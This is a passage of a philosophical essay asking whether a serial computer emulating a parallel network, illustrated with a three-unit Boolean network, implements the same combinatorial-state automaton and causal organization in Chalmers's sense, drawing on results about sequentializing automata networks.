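# Whether a serial emulation reproduces the fine-grained causal organization of a parallel network

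## The question and the terms needed to state it

A parallel network is a set of units that all compute their next states at the same time, each on its own piece of hardware. Brains are roughly of this kind. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) give the example of the retina, which sends almost a million separate signals to the next stage of the visual system at once. An ordinary computer can produce the same sequence of states with a single processor, which computes the next state of the first unit, stores the result in memory, and does the same for each remaining unit before starting again. This is a serial emulation of the network, also called time-multiplexing because the units take turns on the same hardware. A network step is one update of the whole network, and a machine step is one operation of the processor. The emulation takes many machine steps to complete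 one network step.

For most purposes, the only difference that matters between a parallel network and its serial emulation is speed. Other differences matter when the network has a mind, or might have one. Many philosophers think that a system has its mental properties because of how its parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. On that view, a serial emulation of a brain has the brain's mental properties if it has the same pattern of causes and effects. It is hard to tell by looking whether it does. Billions of cells in the brain act on one another all the time, whereas in the emulation one processor changes one number at a time while nearly everything else in memory stays the same. The stored numbers affect one another only through that processor.

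Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify fourteen objections to the idea that a digital system could be conscious. They disagree among themselves about how good the objections are, but they think the moral stakes are high enough that even a small remaining credence in digital consciousness deserves attention. They count both the brain and the hardware that runs current AI models as truly parallel. The serial case, in which one processor does one thing at a time, is therefore a limiting case and not simply the case of today's AI.

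The question grew out of an exchange in *Scientific American* in January 1990. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, the philosopher Searle (1990) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that this holds for parallel machines too, because a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel one can. Churchland and Churchland replied that brainlike networks do not work by manipulating symbols according to rules, so Searle's argument does not apply to them. They also insisted that how a machine gets from input to output matters. Neither article considers whether a serial computer that works through a network unit by unit gets from input to output in the same way as the network does.

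The terms for stating this question come mostly from the philosopher Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and published in 2012 with one added footnote. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, covers the same definitions and spends more time on where they might fail.

### A network of three units

A very small network is enough to raise the question. It has three units, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0), and all three update together. With a prime for the next state, the rules are A' = B or C, B' = A and C, C' = A xor B. The last of these, "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. Three units with two values each make eight possible states, and the rules fix a successor for every one of them:

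| Present state (ABC) | Next state (ABC) |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 |

In state 110, A and B are on and C is off. Because B is on, A will be on in the next state. Because C is off, B will be off. Because A and B are both on, C will be off, so the next state is 100. Each unit's next state depends on the present states of the other two units, not on its own. If the network is in 000, it stays there. From any other state, it begins alternating between 100 and 001 within four steps. No state leads to 010 or 011, so the network can be in one of those only if it starts there.

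### What it takes to implement an automaton

To say that two machines have the same organization, one needs a description that could be true of both. The simplest candidate is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Its states are bare labels with nothing inside them. Chalmers uses a richer kind, the combinatorial state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of component states:

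(S¹, S², …, Sⁿ)

Each component can take a finite number of values. A rule for each component gives its next value from the whole old list together with the inputs, and similar rules give the outputs. One transition of a CSA therefore has this form:

(I¹, …, Iᵏ), (S¹, …, Sⁿ) → (S'¹, …, S'ⁿ), (O¹, …, Oˡ)

The three-unit network is a CSA with n = 3 and no inputs or outputs, and its rule is (A, B, C) → (B or C, A and C, A xor B).

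Roughly, a physical system implements such an automaton when its causal transitions mirror the automaton's formal ones. More exactly, a physical system P implements a CSA M when there is a division of P's internal state into components (s¹, …, sⁿ), and a mapping f from the states of each component to the values of the matching component of M, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs, that satisfy the following condition for every transition of M. If P is in a state with f(s¹) = S¹, …, f(sⁿ) = Sⁿ and receives inputs that map to I¹, …, Iᵏ, this reliably causes P to enter a state that maps to (S'¹, …, S'ⁿ) and to produce outputs that map to O¹, …, Oˡ.

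The words "every" and "reliably causes" extend the definition to transitions that never occur. The three-unit network may alternate between 100 and 001 for an entire run, but a machine implements its CSA only if the machine would also go from 111 to 110 if it were ever in 111. This counterfactual condition makes the definition much harder to satisfy by luck. The network's table imposes eight constraints, each of which picks one successor out of eight, so a table filled in at random would match it about once in 17 million tries (8⁸). For a CSA with a thousand components and ten values for each, Chalmers puts the chance below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so walls and rocks do not satisfy the definition.

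A component often depends on only a few of the others. Chalmers adds in the 1996 paper that one can then require narrower conditionals that mention only those few. Each of the network's three units depends on two others, which can be in four combinations, so there are twelve narrow conditionals. For example, if B and C are both off, A goes off, whatever A was before. The table already implies that A would go off in that case. The narrow conditional adds that the states of B and C make it go off.

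Each component must also correspond to a distinct physical region, a requirement that matters a good deal for emulations. Suppose a wheel has eight positions, one for each state of the network, and a mechanism that moves it from each position to the correct next one. The wheel implements the finite-state automaton whose eight states are labels with no internal structure. It would also implement the CSA if the mapping allowed "A is on" to mean that the wheel is at 100, 110, 101 or 111, with B and C defined the same way. But the wheel has no separate parts corresponding to A, B and C, so the requirement of distinct regions rules it out. Chalmers shows that without some requirement of this sort, implementing a CSA would take no more than implementing the corresponding finite-state automaton. He is less sure that distinct regions are exactly the right requirement. Computers with virtual memory,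 which store a given item wherever there is free space, seem to be real implementations but may not meet it, and he leaves open whether a weaker kind of independence would be enough.

### Causal organization and what depends on it

A system's causal organization, which Chalmers calls its causal topology, is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links between them work. A CSA description specifies a division into parts, the possible states of each part, and how those states depend on one another. Chalmers takes causal organization to consist in exactly these things, so two systems share a causal organization when both implement a CSA that captures it.

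Causal organization is always relative to a grain, meaning how finely one divides the system into parts, states and moments. Nearly everything implements some trivial combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), so sharing a very coarse one means little. For minds, Chalmers wants a grain fine enough to determine what causes behavior, which he guesses is the level of neurons or higher in the brain. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, find this too loose. They argue that many grains fit the same abstract description and that the formal transitions alone do not determine which one counts, so they ask for a criterion that comes from the system's own dynamics. The same problem arises for emulations. Three wired-up units and a computer that runs a program for them plainly differ at the grain of transistors. If they share an organization, they share it at the grain of units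 and network steps, and anyone who relies on that must explain why that grain is the relevant one.

An organizational invariant is a property that a system keeps through every change that preserves its causal organization. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a neuron with a chip that responds to inputs in the same way, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An airplane on the ground can keep its causal organization, but it is no longer flying. Similarly, if metal parts replaced the digestive organs one by one while preserving the pattern of causes, the system would eventually stop breaking down food.

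Chalmers holds that most mental properties survive any change that preserves causal organization. The exceptions are properties that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge, since a person who knows something and then moves to a place where it is false no longer knows it. He argues that properties like belief, learning and perception are defined by their causal roles, so whatever preserves the roles preserves the properties. Conscious experience is not obviously definable in this way, so he gives a separate argument for it, based on gradually replacing the parts of a brain. He has since clarified that he means organization and experience are connected by the laws of nature. A system with the right organization and no experience remains possible in the widest sense, but not in a world with our laws. In the 1996 paper he was more guarded, and said it was not implausible that minds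 arise from causal organization, but not obvious either.

### Same function, same automaton, same experience

The claim that a serial machine can do whatever a parallel one does may mean that the two compute the same function, that they implement the same combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), or that they have the same experience, if they have any. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next.

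A serial emulation can easily compute the same function as a parallel network, where a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Searle was right that serial and parallel systems are computationally equivalent in this sense, but we learn very little from this about the inside of either machine. Chalmers describes one automaton that answers zero to every number, and another that tests exhaustively whether the number is prime and then answers zero in either case. They compute the same function but have almost nothing else in common. The eight-position wheel also computes the same function from present state to next state as the three-unit network, but it does not implement the network's CSA. The proofs that different formal models of computation are equivalent have the same limit. As Campero and colleagues stress, these proofs concern which functions a machine can compute and leave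 open the methods it uses.

Campero and colleagues go further, writing that serial and parallel machines cannot use the same methods to compute those functions. If that were true without qualification, the answer to the question about emulations would simply be no. But they make the remark in passing, and they list it among considerations that conflict more with the letter of computational functionalism (the view that computational organization determines consciousness) than with its spirit. Whether the remark is true also seems to depend on the grain of description. The emulation's method is certainly different from the network's when described in machine steps. It may be the same when described in network steps, but one has to examine a particular emulation in detail to find out.

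Inferring the same experience from the same CSA requires the premise that experience is an organizational invariant. Searle would reject this premise, because he thinks a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated stomach is a stomach. Others accept something close to it, with conditions. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) define implementation much as Chalmers does, but they think consciousness also requires the states in the mapping to be real, causally effective distinctions in the system, not groupings chosen by an observer. They do not claim that present digital systems have the organization that matters. They also report a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues based on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal powers. According to this argument, an ordinary stored-program computer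 could match another system's function completely and still differ from it in experience. So one can consistently grant that an emulation implements the network's CSA and deny that it shares the network's experience. If the emulation does not implement the CSA, Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think that it shares the experience.

The claim about the CSA is therefore the one to examine first, and one can check it on an actual machine. The first step is to confirm that the program makes the right transitions, since a careless order of updates can spoil them. The second is to map memory cells to units and specify which machine steps mark the end of a network step. The third is to ask what the machine would do from states it never enters, such as 010. The last is to trace the causal path from one emulated unit to another, which always runs through the same memory and bus. If the emulation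 runs inside another program, that path has to hold through every layer of software.

A machine that passes the test implements the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) by Chalmers's definition, but there are several objections that this is not enough. Some philosophers set stricter conditions on implementation. Integrated information theory measures something other than implementation. Another objection is that the parts of an experience must occur at the same instant, and brain recordings provide some evidence about whether this is so. The argument against all of these objections is based on replacing a brain part by part until a single processor does all the work.

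## Writing a serial program that makes the same transitions

The obvious program gives each unit one memory cell and has the processor go around the cells, replacing each value with the unit's next state. For the three-unit network it has three lines, where ":=" means that the processor works out the right-hand side and stores the result in the cell on the left:

- A := B or C
- B := A and C
- C := A xor B

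These are the network's rules, but the program does not make the network's transitions, because cell A already holds A's new state when the processor reaches the second line. By the third line, both A and B have changed.

### Updating in place

The table follows the program from each of the eight states.

| Start (ABC) | After line 1 | After line 2 | After line 3 | Network's next state | Right? |
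|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | yes |
| 100 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 001 | no |
| 010 | 110 | 100 | 101 | 101 | yes |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | 101 | 100 | no |
| 001 | 101 | 111 | 110 | 100 | no |
| 101 | 101 | 111 | 110 | 111 | no |
| 011 | 111 | 111 | 110 | 101 | no |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 110 | 110 | yes |

The program gives the correct next state from three of the eight states. In state 100, only A is on, and in the network it turns C on at the same moment that it turns off. In the program, A turns off before C updates, so C stays off and the state remains 000 from then on. From the six states other than 000 and 100, the program ends up alternating between 101 and 110, whereas the network ends up alternating between 100 and 001. A one-step test from 010 would not reveal the error.

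Changing the order of the lines does not help much. The best of the six possible orders is C, B, A, which gives the correct next state from four of the eight states, and the worst is B, C, A, which does so from two. Longer sequences that update some units several times also fail, because the first update merges two states that the network sends to different successors. States 000 and 100 differ only in A, and A's rule ignores A's own state, so updating A first turns both into 000. Later updates then cannot take one to 000 and the other to 001, as the network does. Starting with B merges 000 and 010 in the same way, and starting with C merges 000 and 001. The same argument applies to any network in which no unit reads its own state and every unit affects some other unit. For such networks, a serial program needs either more memory or different rules.

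The faulty program emulates a different parallel network. *Complexity of limit cycles with block-sequential update schedules in conjunctive networks* (2022) points out that updating units one at a time always has the same effect as running some parallel network with other rules. Here those rules are A' = B or C, B' = C, C' = B and not C. No unit in this network depends on A, because the program always erases A's old state before any other unit reads it, and C now depends on itself. So a mistake in the order of updates changes which units affect which, as well as giving some wrong answers.

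### Keeping the old states until every unit has read them

The usual fix is double buffering, in which the program keeps the old and new states in separate cells. In the simplest version, the processor computes A2 := B or C, then B2 := A and C, then C2 := A xor B, and only then copies A2, B2 and C2 back into A, B and C. Starting from 100, the new cells are set to 001 while the old cells still hold 100, so C2 gets the right value. None of the three computations writes to a cell that another one reads, so their order makes no difference. Each computation also applies one of the network's own rules to the corresponding unit's inputs.

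The program can avoid the copying by using one more memory cell as a pointer to the bank that holds the present states. The processor reads the current bank, writes the three new states into the other, and flips the pointer. Nehaniv (2003), in *Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network*, describes keeping two copies and exchanging them as the normal practice when a sequential computer runs a cellular automaton (a grid of identical units that update together). With this method, A's state alternates between two cells, which complicates the question of which memory cells count as which unit.

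The program can also make fewer copies than in the first version. *Memoryless computation* (Gadouleau and Riis, 2011) shows that it need only save the old states of all the units but one, and then update every unit in its original cell. The unit updated last needs no copy because no other unit reads it after it changes. The counts below treat working out one rule and storing the result as one machine step. A real processor needs several operations for this, and a few more to keep its place in the program.

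| Method | Cells, 3 units | Machine steps, 3 units | Cells, n units | Machine steps, n units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place (wrong transitions) | 3 | 3 | n | n |
| Double buffering, copying back | 6 | 6 | 2n | 2n |
| Saving n − 1 old states first | 5 | 5 | 2n − 1 | 2n − 1 |
| Double buffering with a pointer | 7 | 4 | 2n + 1 | n + 1 |

### How little extra memory is enough

All the methods that work in this table roughly double the memory. Some networks can manage with much less, but the savings come from changing what the processor reads. The three-unit network needs only one spare cell, D:

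- D := A xor B
- A := B or C
- B := (D xor B) and C
- C := D

The third line needs A's old state, which the second line has overwritten. The processor recovers it by XORing D with B, since (A xor B) xor B is A. The program gives the correct next state from all eight states. But the line that computes B's new state no longer reads cell A. It reads B's own cell instead, which B's rule in the network never does.

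Bridoux (2018), in *Sequentialization and Procedural Complexity in Automata Networks*, studied how many spare cells a network needs if the program may write to each cell only once per network step. The three-unit network cannot do with fewer than one, because the argument about merged states holds even if the programmer is free to change the rules. Whichever unit gets its final value first, two states with different successors become the same. Bridoux also proved that the shortest program, with any amount of memory, has as many steps as there are units that ever change plus the smallest possible number of spare cells. For this network that makes four, so the program above is as short as possible. (The pointer version also takes four steps, but it does not leave its results in fixed cells, as Bridoux's definition requires.)

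For larger networks, the saving varies widely. *On the cost of simulating a parallel Boolean automata network* (Bridoux, Guillon and colleagues, 2017) shows that, when the order of updates is fixed in advance, a network of n on–off units needs between n/2 and 2n/3 + 2 spare cells in the worst case. A later paper by Bridoux lowered the upper figure to about n/2 plus a logarithmic term. Even when the programmer can choose the order, some networks need about n/3 spare cells. Sparse wiring can reduce the number, which never has to exceed the wiring's pathwidth, a measure of how far the wiring is from a simple chain. A chain of a million units, each linked only to its neighbors, has pathwidth 1 and so needs at most one spare cell.

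### Changing one register at a time with no spare memory

If the program may write to the same cell more than once, it needs no spare memory. The standard example is the xor swap, which exchanges the contents of two cells without the third cell that most programmers would use to save one value. It takes three steps: x := x xor y, then y := x xor y, then x := x xor y. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, the cells hold (1, 0) after the first step, (1, 1) after the second, and (0, 1) after the third. The first step stores the xor of the two values in x, and the next two steps use it to put each original value in the other cell.

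*Computation with No Memory, and Rearrangeable Multicast Networks* (Burckel, Gioan and Thomé, 2013) surveys the general form of this trick. An in situ program changes one register at a time and uses only the registers that hold the input. Burckel proved in the 1990s that such a program exists for every mapping from the states of n registers to states of the same registers, if each register has finitely many values. One step of a finite parallel network is a mapping of this kind, so every such network has a serial program that makes the same transitions using only the registers that hold the network's state.

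The programs are also short. If different states always have different successors, 2n − 1 steps are enough for n registers. Gadouleau and Riis show that this bound cannot be lowered, because exchanging two states that differ in every register, while leaving all others alone, takes exactly that many. For mappings that send several states to one successor, Burckel and colleagues use a three-stage program that rearranges the states so that those with the same successor are adjacent, merges each group, and then moves the merged groups to their final places. The straightforward version takes 5n − 4 steps, and ordering the groups better reduces this to 4n − 3. Gadouleau and Riis independently reached the same figure for registers with any finite number of values. Whether this is the best general bound was left open, but computer experiments led Burckel and colleagues to suspect that the factor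 4 could be reduced to 3.

The bound of 4n − 3 allows nine steps for the three-unit network, which sends both 110 and 001 to 100. Five are enough:

- C := (A and not C) or (C and not A and not B)
- A := A xor B xor C
- B := (A xor B) and not C
- C := A xor C
- A := A or B

Starting from 110, the five lines take the cells through 111, 111, 101, 100 and finally 100, which is the right successor. The program also gives the right successor for the other seven states. Yet none of its lines is a rule of the network. The first line makes C depend on all three units, including itself, and stores a value that is neither C's old state nor its new one. Over the whole network step, A's new state still depends only on the old states of B and C, as it must if the transitions are right, because A's own old state cancels out in the calculation.

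So the theorem guarantees the table of transitions but very little about how the processor produces it. Gadouleau and Riis state that each instruction can be arbitrarily complex. In a network of a thousand units, where each unit reads ten others, one line of the in situ program might have to read all thousand cells. Instructions that read at most two cells cannot produce every mapping without spare memory, but they can with one spare cell. *On simulation in automata networks* (Bridoux, Gadouleau and Theyssier, 2020) considers programs that change one register at a time and may use new rules at each step. Such programs can produce every mapping of n registers only if the wiring lets every register influence every other, at least indirectly, and at least one register reads all n. A particular network may need less, but anyone who relies on the general theorem has to allow for a register that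 reads all n.

Burckel's theorem also allows a register's rule to change each time the processor returns to it, as the two lines for A above do. The results are weaker if each register must keep a single rule, as each unit in the network does. Bridoux, Gadouleau and Theyssier report an exhaustive computer search showing that every mapping of three on–off units is still obtainable, though the rules may differ from the original ones. This fails for two on–off units, for example when the first copies the second and the second takes the opposite of the first. With three or more values per unit, some mappings are unobtainable at every network size from two units up. In *Complete Simulation of Automata Networks*, Bridoux, Castillo-Ramirez and Gadouleau (2015) proved that no fixed set of n rules, one per register, can generate every mapping of n registers, although n + 1 rules on n + 1 registers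 can.

These results seem to matter less to the question about causal organization than double buffering does, even though they are much harder to prove. They show that serial updating can always produce the right successor from every state, but they leave open whether the rule that made A depend only on B and C is preserved anywhere in the program.

### Letting the units update in any order

Nehaniv's theorem takes the opposite approach, using more memory but leaving the units' own rules unchanged. Under the theorem, any parallel network, even an infinite one if each unit has finitely many neighbors, has an asynchronous counterpart in which each unit goes through the same sequence of states as in the original. The units can update in any order, as long as each one keeps getting a turn. A single processor can therefore run the counterpart by updating the units one at a time, even at random.

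Each unit in the counterpart stores its current state, its previous state and a counter that runs 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. When a unit's turn comes, it does one of the following:

- If any neighbor's counter is one behind its own, it does nothing.
- If no neighbor is behind and its own counter is 1 or 2, it only advances the counter.
- If no neighbor is behind and its own counter is 0, it applies its original rule, saves its old state as the previous one and sets the counter to 1. For any neighbor whose counter is already 1, it uses that neighbor's previous state.

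Suppose the three-unit network starts at 100 with all counters at 0, and the processor visits A, B and C in that order. A turns off, but the program stores 1 as its previous state. When the processor reaches C, A's counter is 1, so the processor uses A's previous state and C turns on. The result is 001, whereas the program that updated in place gave 000. If the processor returned to A too early, B's counter would be one behind A's, and A would stay as it was. With this order of visits, the processor needs two more rounds to bring the counters back to 0, so one network step takes nine visits.

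Units can get out of step with one another, but Nehaniv proves that two units d links apart never differ by more than (d + 2)/3 network steps, rounded down. In the three-unit network, where all units are neighbors, that means at most one step. The counterpart needs moderately more memory, with 3q² states for a unit that originally had q, or 12 for an on–off unit. *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (Baburin, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 4q, or 8, for cellular automata with the standard grid neighborhoods.

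The serial program is also slower because units often have to wait. In *Life Won't Wait!*, Hayes, Janes and Moore proved upper limits on the slowdown when units update in random order. These limits depend only on how many links the most connected unit has. A single processor still has to visit every unit, which adds a great deal of time for a brain-sized network.

Nehaniv's construction preserves the dependencies that an in situ program may disrupt, because each unit applies its original rule to the states of its original neighbors. If one unit affects a second in the original network but the second does not affect the first, the construction adds a connection from the second to the first. This prevents the first unit from discarding a state before the second has read it. The connection lets the second unit delay the first, but not change the sequence of states that the first goes through.

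## Matching the emulation's parts and moments to the network

A program that makes the right transitions may still not implement the network's combinatorial state automaton (CSA), because the definition also requires a mapping. Some part of the machine must count as unit A, some condition of that part must count as "on", and some moments must count as the ends of network steps. The mapping is easiest to check in the double-buffered program that copies its results from the spare cells A2, B2 and C2 back into A, B and C.

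### The definition clause by clause

The components are the memory cells A, B and C, and the mapping sends a stored 1 to "on" and a stored 0 to "off". The spare cells, the processor and the stored program correspond to nothing in the network, but the mapping doesn't require them to. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, points out that a computational model can describe a machine accurately without describing it completely. The network's own CSA, for example, leaves out the network's wires and power supply.

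The definition then requires eight conditionals, one for each state of the network. For example, if the cells hold 110, that must reliably cause them to hold 100 next. This conditional is true if "next" means at the end of the network step, when the processor finishes the sixth line and returns to the first. It is false if "next" means one machine step later, because by then the processor has only written to A2 and the cells still hold 110. Rescorla's definition similarly allows the longer interval, since it requires the right successor at the next stage of computation, and one stage of the network's computation can take many processor operations.

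On this reading all eight conditionals hold, and so do the twelve narrower ones, which mention only the units that a given unit depends on. The line A2 := B or C reads only cells B and C, so if both hold 0, A will hold 0 at the end of the network step whatever it held before. The initial contents of the spare cells make no difference, because the program overwrites each cell before reading it. This network has no inputs. If it did, the emulation would have to hold each input fixed for a whole network step, or units updated early would respond to different inputs from units updated late.

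So the emulation implements the network's CSA, provided that the program is intact and the processor is at the start of its cycle.

### The program and the processor's place in it

These two provisos are needed because the definition, taken literally, requires transitions that the machine does not make. Suppose the cells hold 110, the spare cells hold 001, and the processor is about to start copying. The network step will end with 001 in the cells, although the successor of 110 is 100. The machine will also reach the wrong state if someone has changed "or" to "and" in the first line. In both cases the cells match state 110 under the mapping, so the definition requires a transition to 100.

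Every implementation needs some proviso of this kind. The wired network would also fail if someone cut the wire from B to A. In the 1996 paper, Chalmers requires the right transition however the system came to be in its state, perhaps with an exception for extraordinary circumstances in the environment. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that what counts as a reliable transition probably varies with context.

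The emulation's provisos go further because they concern the machine itself. The program does the job that the wiring does in the network. If anything could count as a background condition, a computer with an empty memory would implement the network on the condition that its memory contained the right program. It would also implement every other network that fits in its memory, and the causal organization would come from the condition rather than the machine. It is reasonable to require that the conditions actually hold throughout the run and that the structure they mention be part of the machine. The emulation meets this requirement, since its program is in memory and stays the same during the run, much as wires do. But the three cells then do not implement the network by themselves, because the implementing system has to include the processor and the program.

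One can avoid the proviso about the program by counting the program's cells and the processor's position as additional components. This gives a much larger CSA, whose transitions hold from every state, including states in which memory contains a different program. But the network's rules are then part of the larger automaton's state rather than among its own rules, and one recovers the network's CSA only by holding that part of the state fixed.

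The processor's position changes at every machine step, so it cannot be a standing condition. It is more useful for picking out when to look at the cells, which is each time the processor returns to the first line. An observer could find these moments from the processor's physical state, without knowing what the network is supposed to do.

Not every serial emulation has such moments. In Nehaniv's construction, where the processor may visit the units in any order, one unit can be a step ahead of another. In the three-unit network, one can still recover a complete network state by taking the previous state of any unit that is ahead. In a larger network, units far enough apart may differ by two steps or more, and each unit stores only its current and previous states. Memory may then never contain a complete state of the network at any one moment, even though every unit goes through the right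 sequence. Chalmers's definition refers to a system being in a whole list of component states, so it seems to exclude this emulation unless one may assemble the list from different moments.

### A separate region for each unit

The definition also requires each component to have a distinct physical region, which must contain all the physical differences that determine the component's value. The program that copies its results back meets this requirement, because whether A is on depends only on what cell A contains.

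The version with a pointer is harder to classify. It has two banks of three cells, and the pointer indicates which bank holds the present states. Suppose the first bank holds 100 and the second holds 001. When the pointer flips from the first to the second, A goes from on to off and C goes from off to on, but none of the six cells changes. A's state therefore depends partly on the pointer, which is outside both of A's cells. Including the pointer in A's region does not help, because it would have to be in B's and C's regions too, and the three regions would overlap.

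One could map A to a fixed cell, its cell in the first bank, but that cell holds A's present state only at every second network step. If the first bank is examined only at those steps, it implements a CSA, but each of its rules combines two network steps. A's rule becomes (A and C) or (A xor B), which depends on all three units, whereas A's rule in the network depends only on B and C.

Virtual memory, the case that made Chalmers doubt his requirement, uses pointers similarly. For these cases he suggests either a weaker independence condition or a two-stage definition. In the first stage, the machine implements a more complex CSA under the usual conditions. For the pointer version, the components of this CSA would include the six cells, the pointer, the program and the processor's position. In the second stage, the complex CSA has to stand in a suitable mathematical relation to the network's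 CSA. Here, A would be on when its cell holds 1 in whichever bank the pointer indicates.

The second stage has the advantage of involving no physics or causation. But, as Chalmers says, the account now depends on this relation. If any relation is allowed, the eight-position wheel passes too. The two cases do seem to differ in what it takes to change one unit. To turn A off in the emulation, one writes 0 into A's current cell, which can be found using only the pointer. Turning A off on the wheel while leaving B and C alone requires knowing the states of B and C, because they determine where the wheel must go. Requiring that the location of one unit's state not depend on the states of the others would therefore admit the pointer version and exclude the wheel, though Chalmers does not propose this condition.

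Sprevak is more critical. He argues that distinct regions are not necessary for implementation, and his examples go beyond pointers. A machine could use different radio frequencies in the same place for different components. It could also use a mercury delay line, an early kind of computer memory in which pulses travel through the same stretch of liquid and differ only in their timing. An emulation that stored its units in a delay line would have no fixed region for any of them. Sprevak also argues that distinct regions are not sufficient, because requiring them still allows trivial implementations. He nevertheless thinks that the idea of independent components is basically right, and would explain independence in terms of what the physical features represent. That would be a large change for anyone who wants causal organization to depend only on causes.

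Rescorla thinks that for most kinds of computational model there is no fact about whether a "memory location" is a physical place or a virtual one whose physical place can change, and that a designer may stipulate which she means. This seems right for designers, but whether a machine has a mind should not depend on a stipulation. The stipulation settles which of two descriptions is under discussion, and each description is either true or false of the machine. The pointer version implements the network's CSA only on the virtual reading, so someone who thinks that minds depend on implementing the CSA has to say which reading they mean.

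### The states between network steps

The copying version has a different problem. The table shows this version going through one network step, from 100 to 001. The spare cells start with 100 because they still hold the result of the previous step.

| Line just completed | Cells A, B, C | Cells A2, B2, C2 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 100 | 100 |
| A2 := B or C | 100 | 000 |
| B2 := A and C | 100 | 000 |
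| C2 := A xor B | 100 | 001 |
| A := A2 | 000 | 001 |
| B := B2 | 000 | 001 |
| C := C2 | 001 | 001 |

After the fourth and fifth lines, the three main cells hold 000, a mixture of old and new values. The network never enters 000 while it alternates between 100 and 001, and it would stay in 000 if it were there. On the way back from 001 to 100, the cells hold 101, which would lead to 111 in the network. With n units, each network step has n − 1 points at which only some of the cells have received their new values.

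Logos Con Carne's *Failed States (part 1)*, a blog post about Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), objects that in a brain one mental state follows another with no mental states in between. A serial emulation with a memory location for each of 86 billion neurons passes through billions of "illegal" combinations for every legal one, and the post argues that it is hard to see what makes the legal one special. *Failed States (part 2)* adds that a CSA requires each state to lead immediately to the next, and that this does not happen in the serial machine.

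The objection is correct at the grain of machine steps. With the mapping used here, the emulation goes from 100 to 100 several times and then to 000, and the network's rules allow none of these transitions. The usual reply is that implementation is relative to a grain, and that the emulation implements the network's CSA at the grain of network steps. This reply would be worthless if one could defend any claim of implementation by ignoring the moments that don't fit, so there should be an independent reason for ignoring these.

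One reason is that no instruction uses the mixtures of old and new values. The last three lines read only the spare cells, so they never use A's new value together with B's or C's old one. The faulty program that updates in place also produces mixtures, but it goes wrong because its second line uses A's new value with C's old one. The individual values do matter during copying, since changing A after the fourth line would affect the next network step, but their combination has no effect. One can therefore tell from the program whether it is legitimate to ignore the moments in between.

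Parallel hardware also passes through states that its description leaves out. Logos Con Carne's *Intermediate States* (2019), an earlier post by the same blogger, describes a simulation of a nine-gate adding circuit. When one input changed from 0 to 1, the change took eight ticks to reach the sum output. The carry output, which should have stayed at 0, went to 1 at the fourth tick and back to 0 at the seventh. Ordinary computers avoid errors by reading such outputs only on a clock signal, after they have settled. A wired version of the three-unit network would need the same precaution, so false values at intermediate moments cannot by themselves disqualify a machine. The blogger accepts that such values do not matter in an adder, but doubts that we can ignore any state of a physical system like a brain.

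The comparison is imperfect because the adder's false values occur before the computer stores its results, whereas the mixtures in the copying version occur in the cells that count as the units. The pointer version is closer to clocked hardware, since all its unfinished work takes place in the bank that is not in use, and the present state goes from 100 to 001 in a single machine step when the pointer flips. Logos Con Carne discusses this method but finds it unsatisfactory, because only an address makes one bank the real state.

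The objection does not fit the brain very well either. Logos Con Carne notes that neurons do not change in step, and the blogger considers counting a new state whenever any neuron changes. Counted this way, the brain's state also changes roughly one component at a time. But a change in one neuron can begin to affect its neighbors immediately, so these small changes are part of the brain's own dynamics. The emulation does not pass new values to the other units until the round is over, so its mixtures of old and new values are not part of the network's dynamics.

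The reply about grain therefore seems enough to defend the claim that the emulation implements the CSA. It is less helpful to someone who thinks a mind must be in a definite state at every instant and wants to know what that state is while the cells hold 000. The reply is also compatible with a theory that allows only one grain only if the network steps occur at that grain.

### Why a serial machine cannot avoid both problems

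No program that changes one cell at a time can both keep the units' regions separate and avoid mixtures when more than one unit changes. The copying version passes through mixtures, and the pointer version lacks separate regions. If each unit's state depends only on its own region and the regions do not overlap, each machine step changes the state of at most one unit. Going from 100 to 001 changes two units, so the cells must at some point match neither the old state nor the new one.

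If each unit has its own pointer, A's region consists of its two cells and its pointer, and no two regions overlap. But the processor has to flip the three pointers one after another, so mixtures of old and new states occur again between flips.

| Program for three units | Separate region for each unit? | Free of mixtures? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying back, one cell at a time | yes | no |
| One pointer for all units | no | yes |
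| One pointer for each unit | yes | no |
| Copying back, all three cells at once | yes | yes |

Ordinary processors can write many bits, often 64, in one operation, and the last program in the table uses this. It stores A, B and C as three bits of the same memory word, computes their new values one by one, and then replaces all three together. With a 64-bit word, this works for up to 64 on–off units, but only because the write is parallel.

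Requiring both separate regions and a direct transition from each network state to the next rules out every strictly serial emulation, except emulations of networks that never change more than one unit at a time. That position may be defensible, but it needs an argument for why minds require both. Chalmers's definition requires the separate regions, at least provisionally, but does not say how quickly one state has to follow another.

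### Doing two things at once and doing them in either order

In the 1980s, computer scientists had a similar disagreement about whether doing two things at the same time differs from doing them one after the other, in either order. In the usual notation, a|b is a system that does actions a and b independently, and ab + ba is a system that does either a then b or b then a. Interleaving semantics treats the two as equivalent, because an observer who records one action at a time will record ab or ba from either system. Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (1980) is a well-known formalism that uses interleaving semantics.

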